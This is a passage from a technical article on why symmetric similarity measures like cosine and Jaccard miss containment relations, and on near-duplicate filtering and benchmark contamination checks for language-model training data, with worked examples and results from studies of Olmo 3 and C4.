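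Imitating people's judgments is the right goal when those judgments are the standard of success. For example, an online shop may want to list the products that its customers would call similar. In benchmarks of semantic textual similarity, annotators rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and an embedding model does well if its scores rise and fall with the ratings. Baidya classes this as a symmetric task. The order effect in people's ratings is small and hard to replicate, so treating the task as symmetric probably does little harm.

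A contamination check should test whether a model that has learned the general flattening routine can do the one-level exercise, however alike people find the two tasks. People's similarity judgments can be asymmetric when the relation a tool needs to detect is symmetric, and the reverse can also happen. People tend to say that a portrait resembles its subject more than the subject resembles the portrait, but a tool that looks for copies of a photograph should give the same answer in either order. Even if people rated the two flattening tasks as equally alike in both orders, the general task would still cover the simple one and not vice versa.

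It is harder to decide whether guardrails need a directed score. People write the policy and label the examples, so human judgment is the standard, but they judge whether a prompt is harmful, not how much it resembles another prompt.

### What no threshold can fix

Call the general flattening task a and the one-level exercise b, and write the training item first in each pair. The tool should match (a, b), because learning a is enough to do b. It should not match (b, a). Now give it any symmetric score s and any threshold t. Since s(a,b) = s(b,a), there are two possibilities:

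- If the score is at or above t, the tool matches both pairs, and (b, a) is a false match.
- If the score is below t, the tool matches neither pair, and (a, b) is a miss.

Either way, it gets exactly one of the two orders wrong. On a test set that includes every one-way pair in both orders, it will get half of them right, no better than tossing a coin.

The proof holds however good the embedding model is, so a better model doesn't help if the score is still symmetric. Combining cosine with Jaccard similarity doesn't help either, because both stay the same when the inputs are swapped. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) makes the same point about single words. A dog is a kind of animal but not the reverse, and any symmetric measure gives the pair the same score in either order.

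If the errors don't depend on order, a developer should look for missing information, as in the case of the nurse and the would-be murderer, before changing the score.

### When the tool only asks one way

The proof needs both orders of a pair, and most pipelines score only one. A contamination check always compares training text against a benchmark question. If the benchmark contains the one-level exercise but not the general task, the pair (b, a) never comes up, and a threshold that catches (a, b) does no harm. In a search for answers, the query always comes from the user and the passages from the database, so their roles are fixed too.

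This is a good reply, and it means that failing the swap test is not enough to rule out cosine. Ignoring direction causes errors only if the tool receives both pairs where the candidate covers the reference and pairs where only the reference covers the candidate, and the scores of the two kinds overlap. The two kinds can involve entirely different texts. If every pair of the first kind scored above 0.85 and every pair of the second kind scored below 0.75, a threshold of 0.8 would separate them.

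That kind of separation seems unlikely for benchmark questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for training items close to ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, they found many exact copies and a few semantic duplicates. Most of the other high-scoring matches were puzzles of the same type but far easier. Someone who can solve the benchmark puzzles can probably solve these too, but contamination depends on the reverse, which doesn't necessarily hold. A threshold that counts these pairs as matches will overstate the contamination or remove training data that the developer could have kept.

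The reply is weaker for near-duplicate filtering, because the documents' roles depend on which one the filter processes first. A filter that always drops the later document loses nothing if the full article comes before the excerpt, but it loses most of the article if the excerpt comes first.

A developer can find out how much direction matters for a task by labelling a sample of high-scoring pairs and measuring the error rate in each direction. If pairs related in the wrong direction are rare, or errors on them do little harm, cosine similarity may be good enough.

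### Two limits from geometry

Cosine also restricts which sets of scores are possible, whatever the direction of the relation. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the tightest lower bound on the cosine between x and y, given the cosine of each with a third item z:

cos(x, y) ≥ cos(x, z) × cos(z, y) − √[(1 − cos²(x, z)) × (1 − cos²(z, y))]

If both known cosines are 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.81 − √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. This is why Jamaica and Russia came out fairly similar in the example about Cuba. Schubert wanted the bound to speed up search, since a program can use it to rule out many items without comparing them.

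The bound comes from the angles, which obey the triangle inequality. Some texts say that cosine breaks the inequality, which is true of 1 − cosine. In this example, the two short steps are 0.1 each, but the direct step can be as long as 0.38.

The bound weakens quickly as the scores fall. If two cosines are 0.8, the third must be at least 0.28, but if they are 0.71, the third can be about zero. The bound also limits how well one text can match two different things. If a tutorial covers both list flattening and file encryption, and the exercises on these topics have a cosine of zero with each other, the tutorial can't score above 0.71 with both. The 0.80 cutoff used for Open-Platypus would miss at least one of them.

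It gets worse with more topics. Suppose a document has n parts, each with an embedding of length 1 at a right angle to all the others, and the document's embedding is their average. Take the cosine of the first part with this average:

- The first part contributes 1/n to the top line of the cosine formula, and the other parts contribute 0.
- By Pythagoras, the average has length √(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n.
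- The cosine is (1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n.

The cosine is 0.5 with 4 parts and 0.2 with 25. A containment score would be 1 in every case, because the document contains all of each part.

A cleverer way of combining the parts would not avoid this for all of them at once. When the parts are at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with any single embedding add up to at most 1, so if 25 parts all have the same cosine with the document, that cosine is at most 0.2.

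Real encoders only approximate the example. They process text token by token instead of embedding each part separately, and Baidya notes that some models use the numbers for a single summary token instead of an average. The parts of a real document are also rarely at right angles, because they share a language and usually a subject. If every two parts have a cosine of 0.3, the same calculation for 25 parts gives about 0.57 instead of 0.2. A developer can therefore use the formula to judge the direction of the effect, but not to predict a particular score.

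Splitting the document into chunks removes much of the dilution and also makes the comparison directed. If the tool splits the tutorial and keeps the best score of any chunk against the whole exercise, it checks whether some part of the tutorial matches the exercise. Splitting the exercise instead and comparing its pieces with the whole tutorial can give a different result. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) uses smaller pieces, computing the cosine between every entity in one sentence and every entity in the other. Using those cosines to check that each entity in the second sentence has a close counterpart in the first is a different test from checking the reverse.

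### Separate modes for queries and documents

Another way to get a direction from cosine is to embed the two texts differently, as Google's labels for queries and documents do. With made-up numbers, suppose a model gives text a the embedding (4, 3) in both modes, and gives text b (0, 1) as a query and (3, 4) as a document. Then

a as query, b as document: (4×3 + 3×4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

b as query, a as document: (0×4 + 1×3) / (1 × 5) = 0.60

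Text b even has a cosine of only 0.8 with itself across the two modes. This is useful when searching for answers. If a database of forum posts contains the user's exact question, an ordinary symmetric cosine will rank that post first with a score of 1, although it doesn't answer the question.

Sentence Transformers' *Usage* recommends one function for embedding queries and another for embedding documents. These functions add any prompts the model's developers specified. If the model has no such prompts, the two functions behave identically and the score stays symmetric, so using both doesn't guarantee a directed score. A quick check is to embed the same text with both functions and compare the results.

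Search software increasingly leaves this choice to the developer. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, lets developers set a query prefix and a passage prefix when they register a model of this kind, and the requests in its tutorial specify whether the text is a query. *Asymmetric Embeddings*, the Australian Cancer Data Network's guide for people who search a medical vocabulary, warns that leaving out the prefix makes the similarity scores substantially worse without raising an error.

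The choice of model also matters. In Baidya's four English search tests, two models trained for sentence similarity averaged 0.188 and 0.243 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. The other four averaged between 0.437 and 0.638. Baidya attributes the gap to the training objective. That is plausible, but the models also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Separate query and document modes make a score directed, but the direction is the one in the training examples, usually from a question to a passage that answers it. That direction may not track subsumption. If a developer embeds benchmark questions as queries and training text as documents, swapping the two texts can change the score, but the developer still has to test whether the change reflects subsumption.

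Could a directed formula find the direction in ordinary embeddings? Research on language models' representations of words and concepts is mostly discouraging:

- *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* tested models on pairs like dog and animal. When the researchers reversed the pairs and switched the labels to match, accuracy on the "is a kind of" relation dropped by 24 to 29 percentage points.
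- *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) scored four models on how well they captured the direction of such relations. On a scale where zero is chance, the highest score was 0.18.
- *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) examined 97 mathematical structures, some of which are special cases of others. The models' vectors reflected how far apart two structures were in the hierarchy. But the score was higher from the special case to the general one only 54–59% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance.

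These experiments suggest that changing the formula while keeping the same embeddings may not be enough to produce a good directed score. They don't rule one out, because none of them used whole documents or a model trained on examples of one text covering another.

### Neighbours that aren't mutual

Even when every text has just one embedding, a top-k search can return b for a but not a for b. This becomes common when the collection has hubs, which are items among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) generated 10,000 random points and counted how many times each one appeared in the other points' lists of five nearest neighbours. The counts stayed fairly close to the average of five with 3 dimensions but became extremely uneven with 100. A few points then appeared in far more lists than the rest, while "antihubs" appeared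 in few or none.

Across 50 real data sets, the number of dimensions had a correlation of 0.62 with how skewed the counts were. Cosine similarity doesn't prevent this skew. Radovanović and colleagues point out one exception in their random data, which was cosine similarity with normally distributed points, whose directions are spread evenly so that none is central. The researchers don't expect this exception in most practical settings.

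Tversky had come close to this finding decades earlier. In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, he, Yosef Rinott and Charles Newman studied the same count for the single nearest neighbour as a way to test spatial models of similarity. Their theory suggested that a few points would become hubs when there are many dimensions and relatively few points. According to Radovanović and colleagues, the three researchers played this down because the effect seemed to emerge slowly.

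Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, explain that hubs make neighbour lists one-way because a hub can appear in thousands of lists while its own list holds only k items. They cite an image search in which one picture appeared in the top ten of 1,062 other images. Its own top ten could include at most ten of those images, so at least 1,052 of the links ran one way. After the researchers rescaled the distances to account for how crowded each image's neighbourhood was, the most frequent image appeared only 54 times.

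Hubs also occur with learned embeddings. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found that several systems that search for videos by text description returned a few videos extremely often and others never. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that hubs may appear in the results for many unrelated queries. If a guardrail retrieves only the few nearest stored examples, a harmful example that is a hub could crowd out better matches, and one that is an antihub would rarely or never be retrieved.

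Schnitzer and colleagues propose a correction called mutual proximity, which scores items x and y by the share of the collection that is both further from x than y is and further from y than x is. A hub has many close neighbours, so it gets a high score only with items that are closer to it than most of the collection is. The correction makes neighbour lists more mutual, the opposite of what a developer wants from a directed score. It also makes a pair's score depend on what else is in the collection, so a pair that passes now can fail after the collection changes.

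A fixed threshold on every pair avoids one-way links, because if a is close enough to b, then b is close enough to a. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness doesn't occur when neighbours are all the points within a set distance. But when a collection is too large for that and the tool keeps only the top k, the developer has to decide which side to search from. If the tool searches from the training text, a benchmark question that is an antihub may not appear in any list, and then nobody will check it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched from the benchmark, so every question got its own list of candidates.

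## Removing near-duplicates from training data

A near-duplicate filter compares the documents in a collection with one another and keeps only one from each group of near-copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word promotional sentence 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates. Models trained on data like this copied more than 1% of their unprompted output from the training text. Removing duplicates before training made such copying about ten times rarer.

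Most filters measure overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is symmetric. This works well for two copies of the same page, but badly when a short text sits inside a long one. The filter also has to delete one of two matching documents, and the right choice can depend on which one contains the other.

### From documents to likely pairs

The developer first chooses what to treat as one item. Lee and colleagues tried both whole documents and 50-token passages. *CuratorKIT* (2026) is a toolkit for preparing examples for the later stages of training, including preference pairs, which consist of a prompt with a better and a worse answer. To find exact copies of these pairs, it compares the prompt and both answers together. If it compared only the prompts, it would delete a second example that has the same prompt but different answers.

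The filter then breaks each item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. Broder's shingles are n-grams. Lee and colleagues used runs of five tokens, and CuratorKIT uses runs of three characters by default. Longer runs are less likely to match by chance, but editing a word changes more of them.

MinHash, which comes from Broder's 1997 work, compresses each set of n-grams into a short signature. Take the two instructions from earlier, "flatten this nested list" and "flatten a nested list, then sort it by size", with single words as features. They share three of ten distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.3. Now shuffle the ten words, and for each instruction write down whichever of its own words comes first:

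| Start of the shuffled list | Short instruction | Long instruction | Same word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort, list, this, … | list | sort | No |
| nested, by, a, … | nested | nested | Yes |
| this, size, flatten, … | this | size | No |

The two agree exactly when they share the word at the top of the list. The chance of that is 3 in 10, the same as the Jaccard similarity, and Broder proved that the chance equals the similarity for any two sets. After 200 shuffles, the share of agreements is typically within about 0.03 of the true value. Broder thought 100 samples per document reasonable and 200 more than enough. In practice, a hash function replaces the shuffling. It gives every n-gram a fixed, random-looking number, and the n-gram with the lowest number in a document counts as its first.

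C4 has 360 million documents, which make about 65 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare even with short signatures. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of the work. It cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and proposes only pairs that agree on every number in at least one band. If two documents have a Jaccard similarity of s, they agree on a given band with probability s^r, so

P(proposed) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

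Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a project that trained a language model on text about manufacturing, used 20 bands of 20. The formula gives very different results for the two:

| Jaccard similarity | 450 bands of 20 | 20 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 93% |

Both filters are called MinHash, but the second misses about four in five pairs with a similarity of 0.8. A developer who copies someone else's filter therefore needs to know the number and size of the bands as well as the threshold.

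Many filters then check the proposed pairs more carefully. Lee and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided that number by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. They treated a pair as near-duplicates if this edit similarity was above 0.8.

### The same procedure with embeddings

Two photographs of the same product can have the same content but almost no identical pixels. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares embeddings instead of n-grams. It sorts the embeddings into clusters, computes the cosine for every pair within a cluster, and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the item least similar to the centre of the cluster. With 440 million images and 50,000 clusters, this cut the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to under 5 trillion, but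 the method never compares items in different clusters.

Removing half of the images lowered a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, only from 68.74% to 68.27%. The gains on text were smaller. Using C4 and small language models, Abbas and colleagues kept 80% of the data and matched the results of Lee's document filter, which kept 96%.

They adjusted the threshold until the dataset had the size they wanted, rather than deriving it from a definition of a duplicate. A threshold chosen this way may not work for a larger collection. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded 192 million educational web pages from an already deduplicated collection. The more pages they sampled, the closer each page was to its nearest neighbour, and in large samples the gap shrank faster than expected from the trend in small ones. So a fixed threshold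 will delete a growing share of a collection as it gets bigger, even if the new pages are no more repetitive than the old ones.

Developers now use this approach on many kinds of data. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using it to remove about 30% of the training data from a video collection. *SieveIVF* (2026) describes a Tencent pipeline for its Hunyuan models that finds pairs above a cosine threshold, can filter them using text that appears in the images, and groups the rest. The ManufactuBERT pipeline ran MinHash and then SemDeDup, which together removed about 80% of the documents. It averaged the embeddings of each document's chunks, so a copied passage in a long document may barely affect the score, as in the earlier example of a document with many parts.

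### When one text contains the other

Suppose a passage with 40 features appears in full inside a document with 2,000. The containment of the passage in the document is 40/40 = 1, but the Jaccard similarity is 40/2,000 = 0.02, far below any threshold that a near-duplicate filter would use.

The general limit depends only on the sizes. Let A have a features and B have b, with a no larger than b. They can share at most a features, and together they have at least b, so

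J(A, B) ≤ a/b

A filter with a threshold of 0.8 can match two documents only if the smaller has at least 80% as many features as the larger. Edit similarity has the same limit. Turning a 40-token text into a 2,000-token one takes at least 1,960 insertions, so the score can't be above 0.02. Lee and colleagues' second check would therefore also reject the pair.

If c is the containment of A in B, the exact relation is

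J = c / (b/a + 1 − c)

If two documents have a Jaccard similarity of at least t, each has a containment of at least t in the other, because neither document has more features than the two combined. A high Jaccard threshold therefore tests whether each document nearly contains the other. This is a sensible definition of a near-duplicate, but it works poorly for finding excerpts.

The short-passage example also shows why Broder's fixed-size sample can estimate resemblance but not containment. If the filter keeps the 100 lowest numbers from the long document, on average only two of them will come from the 40-feature passage. A faster method in Broder, Glassman and colleagues' *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* is even worse for estimating containment. It looks for runs of consecutive entries that two sorted signatures have in common, but the long document's extra entries fall between the shared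 ones and break up the runs.

### Searching for containment

Database researchers have worked on how to find excerpts without comparing every pair, because they want to find tables that cover the entries in another table. *LSH Ensemble* (Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the query is a list with two entries, Ontario and Toronto. The query's Jaccard similarity is 0.25 with a list of three provinces that includes only Ontario, and 0.17 with a list of 12 places that includes both. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.083, but two shared entries out of 12 is 0.17.) Its containment is 0.5 in the first list and 1 in the second, which reverses the ranking.

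One solution, from Shrivastava and Li's *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (2014), is to pad every stored set with dummy features until all are as large as the largest. For a given query, the Jaccard similarity then depends only on the number of shared features, so it ranks the sets by containment. But the scores can be very small. If the largest set has 2,000 features, a 40-feature query scores 0.02 with a set that contains all of it and 0.01 with a set that contains half. In signatures of 200 numbers, that is about four agreements versus two, too few to tell the cases apart reliably. Zhu and colleagues found that padding missed more matches when the sets varied greatly in size.

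Zhu and colleagues' method groups the stored sets by size and converts the containment threshold into a separate Jaccard threshold for each group. *GB-KMV* (2018), a paper on a later method, explains the conversion, which uses the exact relation between the two measures. For a 40-feature query and a containment threshold of 0.8, the Jaccard threshold is 0.55 for a set of 50 features and 0.016 for a set of 2,000. Zhu and colleagues used the method to search 262 million sets in under three seconds per query, but these sets were table columns, so a developer would have to test it on documents.

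Lee and colleagues' passage filter is a simpler option for text. It finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in two documents and deletes the run from one of them. In C4, 7.18% of the tokens were in such runs, while their document filter flagged only 3.04% of the documents. The passage filter works regardless of document length, but it finds only verbatim copies.

### Which copy survives

Deleting the 2,000-feature document instead of the 40-feature passage inside it would lose 1,960 features. A filter that looks for containment should therefore delete an item only if it keeps another item that contains the deleted one.

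Which of two near-duplicates a Jaccard filter deletes matters less. If two documents have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, each contains at least 80% of the other's features, so deleting either one loses at most a fifth of its features. A high cosine similarity between their embeddings doesn't guarantee that either document contains most of the other's features.

In practice, developers choose which near-duplicate to keep without checking which one contains the other. The Cosmos team keeps the video with the highest resolution. CuratorKIT's embedding filter favours examples that it accepted in earlier runs. When the same text appeared in both training and test data, Lee and colleagues kept the test copy and deleted the training copy.

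Abbas and colleagues tested whether it matters which items are kept. They trained three image models on 40% of the data, keeping the items least similar to the cluster centre, random items or the most similar items. Accuracy on ImageNet was 66.90%, 66.90% and 66.73% respectively. The choice hardly affected average accuracy on images, but the experiment didn't involve excerpts and full documents. There seems to be no published measurement of how much text filters lose by keeping the excerpt.

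A filter can lose more text when it groups its matches into clusters. Broder and colleagues matched every pair of web pages whose similarity exceeded a threshold, then put all pages connected by a chain of matches into one cluster. They warned that consecutive versions of a paper may be nearly identical while version 100 is very different from version 1.

Suppose a document has 100 features, and each new version replaces the five oldest with new ones. Consecutive versions share 95 of 105 features, a Jaccard similarity (J) of 0.90. Version 21 shares no features with version 1, but a threshold of 0.8 puts all 21 versions in one cluster, and the filter keeps only one of them. Because 1 − J satisfies the triangle inequality, there is a limit to how different the two ends of a short chain can be. Two links at 0.8 guarantee a similarity of at least 0.6 between the ends (for cosine, two links at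 0.9 guarantee 0.62), but with five links at 0.8 the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

The largest cluster Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 documents. A cluster that size could be one template with small changes or a long chain, and the developer has to inspect the documents to find out which. Broder suggested avoiding chains by comparing each new document with a single representative of each cluster. If the developer keeps the representative and deletes the rest, every deleted document is similar to one that remains, although the result depends on the order in which the documents arrive.

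### How Reflection filtered the data for Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for a large open-weight model. For the later stages of training, Reflection represented each sample as a set of character 7-grams and excluded a sample if its Jaccard similarity with another training sample was at least 0.95. For comparisons with evaluation samples, it lowered the threshold to 0.80 to catch more possible leaks. The filter used MinHash and LSH to find candidate pairs, then calculated their exact similarity before accepting a match.

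The exact check prevents false matches from a poor estimate, but it can't recover a pair that LSH never proposed. Reflection acknowledges this and calls the procedure a "practical but imperfect control". It adds that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents can have low Jaccard similarity. A 400-character evaluation question has at most 394 distinct 7-grams. At a threshold of 0.80, the size limit allows a matching sample at most 492, so even about 100 characters of introduction can hide a verbatim copy.

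For the much larger body of pretraining text, Reflection used a directed check for evaluation questions, removing any document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in an evaluation sample. The document's length does not affect this percentage. Reflection says it chose these values after testing precision and recall, but its description of the filter gives no error rates.

It used MinHash followed by edit distance to find copies within the pretraining text, and removed whichever document ranked lower on source and quality. It skipped the full edit-distance check for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, and accepted some false matches to run faster.

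### Private text and decisive words

Missed copies matter most when the repeated text is private, because a model is more likely to memorize text that it sees many times. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2022 finding that deduplication makes attacks that extract memorized text considerably less successful. But *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplicating C4 reduced models' memorization only of text that occurred up to about 100 times in the original data, not of text that occurred more often. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that deduplication mostly left the most strongly memorized examples unaffected.

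Part of the reason may be that altered copies also contribute to memorization. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) put made-up passages of 100 tokens into the training data of four models. A copy with 10 tokens replaced at random had 60–65% of an exact copy's effect on memorization. If the original and the altered copy were separate documents, their edit similarity would be about 0.90, high enough to count as near-duplicates in Lee's final check. But their Jaccard similarity on five-token runs would be only about 0.41, so LSH would almost never select the pair for that check.

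The passage filter has a similar gap. When Shilov and colleagues inserted a random token after every 20 tokens of a copied passage, the copy kept 83% of its effect, even though it no longer contained an unbroken run of 50 tokens. They also found many near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a training dataset already deduplicated by document. A passage with 1,000 exact copies in it had, on average, another 3,000 copies in which about 10% of the tokens differed.

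Shilov and colleagues found that memorization depends mainly on shared tokens and little on shared meaning, so an embedding filter is not the obvious tool for private text. Kazdan and colleagues found that as models become more capable, a document and its translation change the model's parameters in increasingly similar directions. The two results are compatible because the first is about recalling particular text and the second is about what a model learns from each document. Private details such as an address and phone number can come to fewer than 50 tokens, so repeating them across thousands of otherwise different documents hardly affects the Jaccard similarity between those documents.

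The opposite error is to delete an example that differs from a common one by a single important word. Lee's filter matched an advertisement for flights from Halifax to Basel with one for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik, and matched Wikipedia pages about two different acting awards. In safety data, the changed word may determine the right answer. For example, two 600-character prompts might ask for help reading the messages on a phone and be identical except that one says "my phone" and the other "her phone". If no 7-gram repeats within a prompt, their Jaccard similarity is 0.97, so a filter with Reflection's 0.95 threshold would delete one of them. If the prompts were 60 characters long, the similarity would be 0.73 and the filter would keep both. The risk is therefore greatest for long examples that share a lot of wording.

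*Fine-T2I* (2026), a set of prompts for image generators, was deduplicated with embeddings rather than MinHash because its prompts often had similar phrasing but differed in critical details. Embeddings may help in such cases, but not reliably. When Abbas and colleagues applied SemDeDup to text, strict thresholds removed templated text in which only a few words, such as a place or a name, had changed.

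Average scores are unlikely to reveal that deduplication has removed a few safety examples. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data were no worse at predicting ordinary text, but such a small loss would hardly affect that measure. There seems to be no published count of how many safety examples filters delete, or test of whether losing them changes a model's behaviour.

Labels offer some protection. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project that trains safety filters for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, removes examples whose safe or unsafe label is predictable from individual words, which should favour examples where a familiar word is misleading. A developer with labelled data can also stop the filter from merging two items with different labels. Pretraining text usually has no labels, so the developer would have to read a sample of the deleted pairs that differ by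 only a word or two.

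## Checking training data for benchmark questions

Benchmark questions that leak into the training data can distort safety evaluations as well as capability scores. If a model has learned the expected answers to a test of honesty or of refusing dangerous requests, it will look safer than it is. On a test of dangerous skills such as hacking, leaked answers make the developer overestimate the danger. They can also hide a real increase in the next model's skill, because the score was already high. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a popular myth, seems to have leaked. Ravaut and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found high overlap between it and two large collections of pretraining text.

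### One pair of tasks in both directions

Two versions of a CodeForces problem show why it matters which task is in the training data and which is in the benchmark. In both, a cake is a polygon with n corners, x of which are marked, and the solver makes straight, non-crossing cuts between marked corners to get as many triangular pieces as possible. The marked corners are fixed in the easy version, while the hard version lets the solver mark up to y more.

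In the easy version, the x marked corners form a smaller polygon, which splits into x − 2 triangles. Wherever exactly one unmarked corner lies between two marked ones, cutting it off gives one more triangle. If the cake has eight corners and 1, 2, 5 and 6 are marked, both gaps contain two unmarked corners, so there are no extra triangles and the answer is 4 − 2 = 2.

In the hard version, the solver also has to decide where the new marks go. A new mark usually adds two triangles, but the last mark needed to fill a gap with an odd number of corners adds three, so it is best to fill the odd gaps first, starting with the shortest. Two new marks, at corners 3 and 7, split the example cake into six triangles.

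If the hard version is in the training data and the easy one is in the benchmark, a model that has learned the hard version only has to set y to zero. If the two are reversed, a model that has learned the easy version can count the triangles once the marks are in place, but it still has to work out where to put them. Knowing the easy version may or may not help it enough to solve the hard one.

Spiesberger and colleagues found the hard version in the training data of Olmo 3 and the easy one in the benchmark. They label such a pair "subset", because the test task is a special case of the training task, and count it as a duplicate. They label the opposite case "superset" and do not count it as a duplicate. In one superset pair, the training task is to decide whether any three sticks in a collection can form a triangle. The test task is to decide whether six sticks can form two triangles, for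 up to 100,000 different stretches of a long list.

Even a training item that covers the test task may not reveal a correct answer. For example, the solution attached to the hard cake problem adds a triangle for every gap, whatever its length. When no new marks are allowed, it returns 4 for the example cake instead of 2, so a model that copied it would fail the easy version.

Coverage can also depend on what counts as part of the task. In another subset pair, the training problem allows more kinds of list than the test problem, but the test lists can be five times as long. A program that is fast enough for the training problem may be too slow for the test problem.

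### Searching the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger's team chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data. The 260GB they embedded consisted of a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from the later training stages, in chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. For each problem in MBPP and CodeForces, the search had four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between the problem and every chunk, and keep the top 0.1%. With roughly 350 million chunks, that leaves about 350,000.
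2. From each of the five training datasets, take either the 100 closest of these chunks or a random 100.
3. Have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label each pair as exact, equivalent, subset, superset or unrelated. For CodeForces it could also choose "related", for pairs that share a technique or an insight.
4. Have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the pairs that the first model accepted as duplicates.

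Exact, equivalent and subset pairs count as duplicates. Cosine similarity only determines which pairs the judge reads, so the search needs no similarity threshold for declaring a match.

Every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate among its closest 100 chunks per dataset, compared with 75.9% of CodeForces problems (or 28.4% counting only the closest chunk). The MBPP figure alone is weak evidence of duplication, because the judge checked hundreds of pairs per exercise, and an error rate of a few per cent would be enough to give nearly every exercise a false duplicate. But about 40% of the MBPP matches sampled from the top 0.1% were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain.

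Under 1% of the sampled pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and was 60–85% above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept some false matches and miss many duplicates that score below it.

The team also sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type. The training task was strictly more general than the test task in 22.6% of the MBPP pairs and 8.0% of the CodeForces pairs. These are the pairs where direction clearly matters. In the most common type, which made up 42.9% of the MBPP pairs and 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the two tasks were different problems that the same algorithm solves.

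The search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger's team think the copies are the likely reason. The Olmo developers have since fixed the error.

### What standard filters remove

To see whether existing filters would have caught the duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues ran several of them on the confirmed pairs:

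| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (a shared run of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule (a shared 13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code embeddings at a cosine of 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
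| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to string matching, because the Olmo team had already run an n-gram filter on the data, which probably removed many of the easy cases. Still, it shows that a second string filter would add little. The embedding filter did no better, which suggests that a cosine threshold of 0.8 can be far too strict for some embedding models.

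Developers mostly rely on string matching. In nine reports on models from seven developers, every named method compares strings. Where the reports give a length, the methods use n-grams of 10 to 20 words or tokens. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

### Where the judge goes wrong

The team tested the first judge on 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the exact and equivalent pairs, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces subset pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP ones. There were 23 CodeForces pairs of each kind, so the percentages correspond to these counts:

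| Judge's label | 23 subset pairs | 23 superset pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or equivalent | 4 | 1 |
| Subset | 12 | 0 |
| Superset | 2 | 12 |
| Related | 4 | 9 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 1 |

The judge also had trouble with direction, but it rarely reversed it. Of the seven subset pairs it missed, it labelled two as superset and failed to detect in the other five that either task covered the other. With so few pairs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 51%.

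The judge wrongly accepted only one of the superset pairs. It misses covering tasks more often than it accepts partial ones, so the team treats its counts as lower bounds.

They also trained two smaller open models on the judge's labels as filters. The CodeForces filter found 83.6% of the duplicates in a held-out set, and 97.3% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. However, the filter may well have learned to miss the same subset pairs as the judge, and these scores would not count those misses because they were also based on the judge's labels.

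### Does training on duplicates raise the score?

Finding duplicates doesn't prove that they inflate scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 (training it further) on duplicates of half of a benchmark and then testing it on both halves. They made most of the semantic duplicates with language models, for example by rewriting a MuSR murder mystery around the same clues. As a control, they trained the model on the closest chunks that weren't duplicates. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and "seen" is the half whose duplicates were in the training data:

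| Training data | MuSR seen / unseen | ZebraLogic seen / unseen | MBPP seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
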